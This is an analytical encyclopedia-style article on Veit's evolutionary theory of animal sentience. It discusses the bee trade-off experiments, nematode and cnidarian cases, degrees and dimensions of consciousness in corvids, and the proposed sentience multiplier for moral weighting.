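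The dispute is about whether heat and sugar interacted. If heat lowers a feeder's appeal by a fixed amount whatever the alternative, a very simple decision rule could produce the bees' choices. Gibbons and colleagues found that, as the alternative improved, visits to the 40% feeders fell more steeply when those feeders were hot. According to Bee-ing Human's *Motivational trade-offs as evidence for sentience in bees*, Jenny Read and Vivek Nityananda re-analysed the data and found no support for the paper's conclusions. They preferred a statistical model that assumes all bees respond to heat in the same way, and it showed no significant interaction when all 41 bees were included.

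Gibbons, Versace and colleagues replied in *Reassessment confirms motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumble bees* (2026). They had excluded nine bees that did not show the expected preferences before the heating. When they restored those nine, their own model, which allows each bee to respond differently to heat, still gave a significant interaction (P = 0.037). They also corrected the P value in the original paper from 0.039 to 0.033. Read and Nityananda (2026) maintained their criticism in *Revised models still do not show evidence for motivational trade-offs modulating nociception*.

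Gibbons and colleagues have a good reason for their model, since the bees differed widely in how they responded to heat. But P values between 0.03 and 0.04 are close to the usual cutoff of 0.05. In a separate memory test, where the feeders were unheated and held only water, bees kept roughly the same preferences, but that test used just ten bees. A larger experiment by another laboratory would settle more than further re-analysis.

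Veit's hypothesis doesn't require an interaction between heat and sugar. An animal that added a fixed negative value for heat to a fixed positive value for sugar would also be using a common currency. But Spurrett's objection applies here too, since an unconscious system could do the same sum.

### How much a trade-off shows

Veit says that a common currency would imply sentience, or at least strongly indicate it, and that researchers can look for one by testing whether a species makes motivational trade-offs. He says it would count heavily against his view if some species couldn't make these trade-offs even though their lives had more pathological complexity than those of species that could. Nobody can check this properly yet, because researchers have no agreed measure of pathological complexity. In 2023 Veit was working on measures with life history researchers at Oxford.

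The behavior of the nematode *C. elegans* suggests that the test is too easy to pass. Whether the worm crosses a strip of harmful copper to reach an attractive smell depends on how strong each one is. It also learns to avoid a smell paired with acid and remembers for up to 24 hours, which resembles the fear learning in *Aplysia*. Irvine assumes that this worm feels nothing and uses it to check proposed signs of pain. If this assumption is right, neither trade-offs nor simple avoidance learning is enough to show sentience.

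Veit can reject the assumption, since he leaves open whether nematodes are sentient. But if he counts trade-offs as strong evidence of sentience in bees and the worm's trade-offs as no evidence at all, he has to explain how the two cases differ.

In *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, Brown and Birch (2025) try to work out which trade-offs count as evidence. A nematode can make a trade-off with as few as three neurons. Two sensory neurons send signals for and against moving forward, and a third adds them up. Hunger changes the result by weakening the signal against moving forward. Nothing in this circuit represents food or danger as things in the world. Crabs and bees, by contrast, combine many kinds of information and remember particular shells or places. Brown and Birch conclude that trade-offs in rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees provide some evidence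 of sentience, while those in nematodes have none of the relevant features.

Veit can't simply adopt this stricter test, because in his account feeling came before rich memory and perception, so the first sentient animals would fail it. The test strengthens the case for bees, but it can't detect the minimal sentience he is looking for in slugs and worms.

The neurobiologist Brembs doubts that even the stricter test would last. He describes how rising dopamine suppresses a male fruit fly's threat-detecting neurons as it courts. Brembs argues that the fly hasn't weighed danger against mating, even though it seems to accept one for the other. As biologists trace the circuits, they may find that more apparent trade-offs involve no weighing. Still, finding a circuit doesn't rule out feeling, because human choices depend on circuits too.

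Brown and Birch also question whether feeling helps animals make trade-offs. Intense pain grabs attention and makes it harder for people to consider their options. An animal in pain might therefore weigh its options less well than one that registered the damage unconsciously. Brown and Birch accept that pain could still drive an older and faster kind of choice, in which the strongest feeling wins. This is close to Veit's view, but Pober's objection that the winning signal need not be felt also applies to it.

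### Jellyfish, sea anemones and plants

Veit excluded cnidarians in his reply to Jablonka and Ginsburg, who had asked how he could leave out animals that have an evaluative system. They excluded cnidarians too, citing among other reasons the lack of a centralised nervous system and of associative learning. Two studies in 2023 undercut the point about learning. Bielecki and colleagues found that the box jellyfish *Tripedalia cystophora* learns to avoid obstacles after bumping into them, and Botton-Amiot and colleagues trained the sea anemone *Nematostella* to associate light with an electric shock.

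Neither result shows that cnidarians feel. The learning is far simpler than the open-ended kind that Jablonka and Ginsburg use as their marker, and Veit's test is whether an animal makes trade-offs. The jellyfish study gives him some support. Bielecki and colleagues got the same learning from a visual centre they had removed from the animal's body, so the learning doesn't need a central place where competing impulses meet. But his "presumably" is still a guess until someone tests whether a jellyfish or an anemone weighs food against harm, as he has said researchers should do.

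Veit also argues against plant consciousness on the grounds that plants lack a central point. He was replying to Özlem Yilmaz, who holds doctorates in plant biology and philosophy and had suggested that plants might have their own version of consciousness. He accepts that plants sense their surroundings, regulate themselves and have at least some form of cognition, but he compares a plant to a company. People in a company share information and coordinate, and outsiders can usefully describe it as if it were an agent, yet nobody thinks it has a single consciousness. A plant's cells likewise make their own decisions, so there would be no conflict for feeling to resolve.

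The argument works only if the function of feeling is to settle such conflicts. It also shows that Veit's description of what would count as evidence against his thesis is too broad. He says plants can face high pathological complexity, and some may well lead more complex lives than a nematode, which makes trade-offs that plants don't. Read literally, his description implies that this pattern should count against his thesis. He can avoid this by limiting the comparison to organisms that must choose one action for the whole body, but he would need to make that limit part of the test.

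### Other lists and the 2026 letter

Nearly 600 academics have signed the 2024 New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. It asserts strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. Veit's list is similar, but he claims strong evidence for bees and says more about slugs.

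In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch asks when the evidence is good enough to require precautions. He calls an animal a sentience candidate if its sentience is a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and he counts octopuses, crabs and insects as candidates. A government could accept this without any view on why feeling evolved. Veit's reasons depend much more on his theory, so they would be weaker if the theory were wrong.

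In *All Animals Are Conscious* (2024), the philosopher Kristin Andrews proposes that scientists stop trying to list which animals are conscious, presume that all of them are, and study what each animal's consciousness is like. Veit shares her interest in differences between species and also doubts that there is a sharp line between sentient and non-sentient animals. But he needs some animals to lack feeling, because his thesis is about what feeling adds. If researchers presume that jellyfish feel, they can't use jellyfish to find out what animals can do without feeling.

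Veit has also joined a campaign to change the law. In *Breaking News*, Veit (2026) announced on 26 November that he was one of 126 academics and professionals who had signed an open letter to ministers at the UK's environment department. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognises octopuses, squid, cuttlefish, crabs, lobsters and shrimps as sentient. But the Animal Welfare Act 2006 covers none of them, and the law on animal experiments covers octopuses but not crabs.

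The letter asks the government to bring other welfare laws into line with the 2022 Act, and to set up a clear process for deciding when new evidence of sentience should lead to a formal review. Ministers can already add animals to the Act, but they have no standing procedure for deciding when to consider it. The signatories think this matters especially for insects farmed as food and animal feed, but they don't ask ministers to recognise insects as sentient now.

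## Degrees of sentience instead of a dividing line, 2020 to 2026

Veit sorts living animals into likely, doubtful and unlikely cases of sentience, but he has argued since 2020 that researchers should stop looking for a line between animals that feel and those that don't. He first made the case in *Drawing the boundaries of animal sentience* (2020), written with Bryce Huebner, a philosopher at Georgetown University. The paper starts from a letter René Descartes wrote in 1646.

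Descartes considered three possibilities. Perhaps no animals except humans are sentient, because only language is plausible evidence of sentience. Perhaps some are, because they behave too flexibly for a purely mechanical explanation. Or perhaps all are, because animals share the same biological mechanisms and differ only in complexity. Descartes concluded that only humans are sentient. He rejected "all" because it would include oysters and sponges. He rejected "some" because any cutoff in complexity would be arbitrary, and because a creature without feelings might behave just as flexibly.

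Hardly anyone accepts his conclusion now, and most researchers assume that only some animals are sentient. Veit and Huebner think this assumption has led to unproductive disputes. In 2016, for example, Brian Key argued that fish can't feel pain because they lack a neocortex, the outer part of the mammalian brain. Many critics replied that other structures might produce pain, and Matthias Michel later concluded that evidence could never settle the question. Veit and Huebner object that failing to settle it matters only if people can learn nothing about animal feelings until they have found the boundary. They would rather study what it feels like to be an echolocating bat, a spider or a fish without a neocortex.

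Jonathan Birch takes the opposite view. Veit and Huebner quote him as saying that nature contains a line between things that have experiences and things that have none, and that evolutionary biologists face the challenge of finding it. Veit and Huebner don't show that he is wrong. Their main evidence is that nobody has found a mark shared by all sentient organisms and no others. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone will find the line soon, but a line could exist without such a mark.

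Veit and Huebner also ask what it would mean to take seriously a minimal form of sentience in all animals, an option Descartes thought absurd. By 2023, however, Veit presumed that jellyfish are not sentient. He had returned to the view that only some animals are sentient, though without a sharp boundary between those that are and those that are not.

Veit repeated his argument against a dividing line twice in late 2026. On 30 October, he reposted the commentary in *Drawing the Boundaries of Animal Sentience* (Veit, 2026), under the question of whether consciousness comes in degrees. A month later, in *Where Does Sentience Begin?* (Veit, 2026), he called the search for a sharp line a mistake. Four days before that second post, he had announced the open letter asking UK ministers for a process to consider more groups of animals for legal recognition. He can consistently do both, since a law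 has to cover a group or leave it out even if nature has no such boundary. But legislators will still need yes-or-no answers, which he wants scientists to stop looking for.

### What "degrees" can mean

People who talk about degrees of sentience may be making any of three claims:

- The boundary is vague, so for some animals there is no definite fact about whether they feel.
- Some sentient animals have richer experience than others.
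- Experience varies along several dimensions, so an animal can be richer than another in one respect and poorer in a different one.

One of these claims could be true even if another is false. Lee (2020), in *Does sentience come in degrees?*, points out that "tall" and "scientist" are both vague words, but a person can be taller than someone else and can't be "more scientist" than them.

In his 2022 article on the Cambrian, Veit writes that the biological world has few hard boundaries. In *Confidence Levels or Degrees of Sentience?* (2022), he adds that sentience differs in richness across the animal tree and takes many forms. In *Pathological Complexity and the Function of Consciousness in Nature* (2025), he complains that researchers treat consciousness as all-or-nothing and that some put it on a single scale. He uses the term "phenomenological complexity" for the many dimensions, variations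 and gradations of experience.

In *Confidence Levels*, Veit comments on a review by Andrew Crump and colleagues of the evidence for pain in crabs, shrimps and their relatives. Crump and colleagues rated how confident people should be about each group. Veit proposes dropping the medium rating for penaeid shrimps, a family that includes many farmed species, and calling them "quasi-sentient", in contrast to animals with human-like sentience.

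Middling confidence that shrimps feel is no evidence that they feel only dimly or partially, though they might. Researchers may be unsure only because few of them have run the relevant tests. Veit and Browning make much the same point in a University of Reading blog post about crows. For most species, they write, scientists are silent about experience because of a lack of research, "not a lack of capacity".

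The claim about vagueness is the hardest to defend. Veit describes the first feeling as a "faint hedonic impulse" and proposes to test species for a felt common currency. Both seem to require a point at which feeling starts. That alone is not a serious problem, because a village can grow into a town without any single house making it one, even though some places are clearly villages and others are clearly towns.

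Lee's argument is more troublesome, because he doubts that feeling has any halfway cases. If being a worm feels like anything at all, however faint, then he counts the worm as sentient, since "even the dimmest light counts." Feelings could then grow richer by tiny steps, but there would still be a sharp line between having no feelings and having the first one.

Veit does not answer Lee in either of his 2022 pieces. He comes closest in the commentary, where he suggests that sentience may turn out to be a bundle of functional capacities. An animal with half of those capacities would then be a natural borderline case. But in the 2022 article he argues that the basis of consciousness is probably one property, evaluation, and not a combination. He could say that evaluation developed gradually, as it surely did. He would still need to show that feeling did too, because gradual change in the underlying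 mechanism doesn't show that feeling also changed gradually.

### Five dimensions and the case of the crow

The claim about dimensions has much better support. In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) proposed describing each species by a profile with five dimensions, and argued that no single scale could rank species as more or less conscious. They wrote that the question of whether a human is more conscious than an octopus "barely makes sense". They were extending a criticism that Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy, Adrian Owen and others had made of the "levels of consciousness" that doctors assign to patients with brain injuries. Describing a patient's condition with one or two numbers leaves out important differences, and the differences between species are probably larger.

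Veit adopted the framework with small name changes. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (Veit, Browning and colleagues, 2025) applied it to corvids, the family of crows, ravens, jays and magpies. One of Veit's five co-authors, the psychologist Nicola Clayton, had helped to devise the framework. The last row of this table draws on Birch and colleagues, and the other findings come from the 2025 review.

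| Dimension | What varies | An example from corvids |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory richness | How finely the animal experiences the world through each sense | Eurasian jays matched real moving objects to videos shown at 120 frames a second |
| Evaluative richness | How many things affect how good or bad it feels, and how small a difference registers | New Caledonian crows judged ambiguous signs more optimistically after using tools |
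| Unity at one time | Whether its experiences at a given moment belong to a single point of view | The two halves of the brain specialise in different tasks but exchange information |
| Unity across time | Whether experience forms a continuous stream, with memories and plans | Western scrub-jays remember what food they hid, where, and how long ago |
| Selfhood | How far it is aware of itself as distinct from the world | Magpies have reportedly noticed a mark on their own body in a mirror |

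Veit and colleagues assume that corvids are conscious and ask what their experience is like. Scrub-jays store nuts, which keep, and insects, which rot, so a bird must remember how old each store is to recover the insects in time. Critics argued that the jays tested had been through so many trials that they could have learned which details to memorise. In later experiments, Eurasian jays passed a surprise test on details they had had no reason to memorise. People can consciously recall such incidental details, so jays may be able to as well. Veit and colleagues add that a jay's memories may be fainter than a person's, because the bird's brain is wired differently.

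Veit and colleagues also disagree with the 2020 paper about whether a bird's experience is unified. Birds have no corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the human cortex, and Birch and colleagues had asked whether every bird might be a pair of cooperating subjects. Veit and colleagues think this overstates the similarity between birds and human patients whose corpus callosum has been surgically cut. The lower regions of a bird's brain are connected, and they make up a larger share of the brain than the cortex does in humans. They suggest that corvids may be partly unified, which could help a bird look for food with one eye and watch for predators with the other.

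The evidence on corvids is thinnest for evaluation, which Veit thinks is the oldest dimension and the core of all the others. In their review, Veit and colleagues name motivational trade-offs as perhaps the strongest evidence of evaluation, but for corvids they cite only an observation of wild birds, in which the less dominant species more readily left cover to feed on a carcass. Other findings add a little support. Corvids will wait several minutes for better food, though not for a larger amount of the same food, and they more often refuse to work after seeing another bird get a reward for nothing. Veit and colleagues conclude that corvids probably have rich evaluative experience, but say that without an explicit scale they can't tell how it compares with that of other species.

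Keepers can use the profile without such a scale. In their blog post, Veit and Browning recommend housing corvids in groups, giving them tools, and introducing new objects slowly because the birds are unusually wary of novelty.

### Kittel's criticism

In his book, Veit works out which dimension came first by eliminating the other four. Maja Kittel, a philosopher at the University of Białystok, doubts that this can be done. In *We don't need a Science of Animal Consciousness*, Kittel (2024) accepts that Veit has a strong positive case for evaluation coming first but finds the eliminations weak. For example, Veit rules out selfhood partly because it seems too much to credit corals, anemones and sponges with a concept of self. Kittel agrees that it is too much, but a bare point of view requires no concepts, and it is hard to see how anything could be good or bad for an animal that lacked a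 point of view.

When Godfrey-Smith made a similar point, Veit replied that an animal can distinguish itself from the world without experiencing a self. Kittel thinks this is fair. The same reasoning also counts against Veit's own candidate, evaluation, since an animal can presumably evaluate things without feeling anything. Kittel argues that nobody can tell whether selfhood came first, because the concepts are too hazy to guide experiments and the results are too ambiguous to clarify the concepts.

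Veit compares consciousness to movement, a general word for many different abilities. Kittel replies that there is no interesting science of movement in general, because studying a bird's feathers reveals little about how a seal swims. If profiles of consciousness differ as much as flying and swimming do, she argues, there will be many sciences of different consciousnesses, and findings about humans may not apply to other animals. Veit would not welcome this conclusion, but Kittel suspects that such an outcome would be fine.

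Veit's 2025 editorial summarises three other commentaries on his book but doesn't mention Kittel. On his view, every conscious animal has a felt common currency, however different the rest of its profile, so he could reply that a single science could study that currency. Kittel notes that in his account evaluation stays at the core as the other dimensions develop. Her conclusion therefore follows only if he is wrong about evaluation, or if researchers can't study it across species.

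Kittel makes a more damaging criticism of the diagram in Veit's book that compares different animals' profiles, saying that Veit fitted it to the data and did not predict it from his theory. Kittel still finds the diagram useful for organising what people already know.

### Predicting experience from a way of life

Veit wants his theory to make such predictions. In his view, experience has drawbacks as well as benefits, so natural selection should have kept each kind only where the benefits outweighed the drawbacks for an animal's way of life. Someone who knew the trade-offs a species faces could then work out which kinds of experience it probably has. The corvid review contains some informal reasoning like this. For example, it argues that birds flying fast among branches need rich vision and a continuous stream of experience. But this argument explains good eyesight that biologists already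 knew about, so it doesn't test the theory.

A real test would require measuring pathological complexity. In the 2022 article, Veit proposes to count the parameters and constraints in the optimisation problem biologists use to model an animal's life. Biologists ask which choices would leave the most offspring in each state the animal can be in. Energy reserves and the risk of predation are typical parameters, and a constraint might be that a bird can't forage and sit on its eggs at the same time. A species has a more complex life history if modelling its life requires more parameters and constraints.

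In his 2025 editorial, Veit refers readers to *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* (2025), which he wrote with Samuel Gascoigne and Roberto Salguero-Gómez, for more on the same project. He describes the aim as a general theory that maps all the design trade-offs animals face. The theory would measure the complexity of a species' strategy for surviving and reproducing but not its experience, so the link between the two would remain a hypothesis to test.

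Behavioural ecologists keep their models small enough to solve, so the number of parameters depends partly on what they leave out. Parameter counts for two species would be comparable only if modellers used the same rules to choose what went into both models. Even then, a single total couldn't show whether a species has rich vision, rich feelings or a long memory.

Another difficulty is that plants could score high on the measure, although Veit attributes feeling only to animals that must choose one action for the whole body. A high score alone therefore wouldn't show that an organism is sentient. Researchers would first have to decide which organisms are sentient, and only then could they use life histories to estimate how rich each one's experience is.

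### The sentience multiplier

Veit argues that as people attribute sentience to more kinds of animals, it becomes less reasonable to give an insect, a bird and an octopus equal moral weight. Their capacity for suffering and pleasure "reasonably scales according to their degree of consciousness". He suggests that pathological complexity could serve as a proxy for evaluative richness and so help to rank animals by a "sentience multiplier", an idea he credits to Browning. He leaves the details to future work.

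An example with invented numbers shows how a multiplier would work. Suppose that poor housing lowers any animal's welfare by 10 points on a scale from the worst to the best life possible for its species, and that the multiplier is 0.5 for a hen and 0.01 for a cricket. The total welfare loss is then 100 × 10 × 0.5 = 500 units for 100 hens and 10,000 × 10 × 0.01 = 1,000 units for 10,000 crickets, so the crickets' housing is the bigger problem. If the cricket's multiplier is 0.001, the crickets' total falls to 100 and the hens' housing becomes the bigger problem.

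The hen ranks above the cricket in both versions, so a ranking can't show which problem is bigger. That requires a ratio, which a count of parameters doesn't provide, because a model with twice as many parameters doesn't imply twice the capacity to suffer. The multiplier would also have to be exactly zero for plants, however complex their lives, which would again divide organisms into those that count and those that don't.

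A single multiplier is also hard to reconcile with the claim that consciousness has several dimensions. Veit can reduce the conflict by basing the multiplier on evaluative richness alone, since sharper eyesight shouldn't make an animal's pain count for more. But Birch and colleagues define evaluative richness by how many things an animal weighs and how finely it distinguishes them, and an animal that makes only crude distinctions could still hurt intensely. How long an experience lasts also matters, and Veit and Browning suggest that corvids may suffer longer from a bad experience because they remember it so well. In 2020, Lee advised discussing intensity, duration and complexity separately until someone can explain what a degree of sentience is. A multiplier would have to combine them, and Veit has not yet proposed how.
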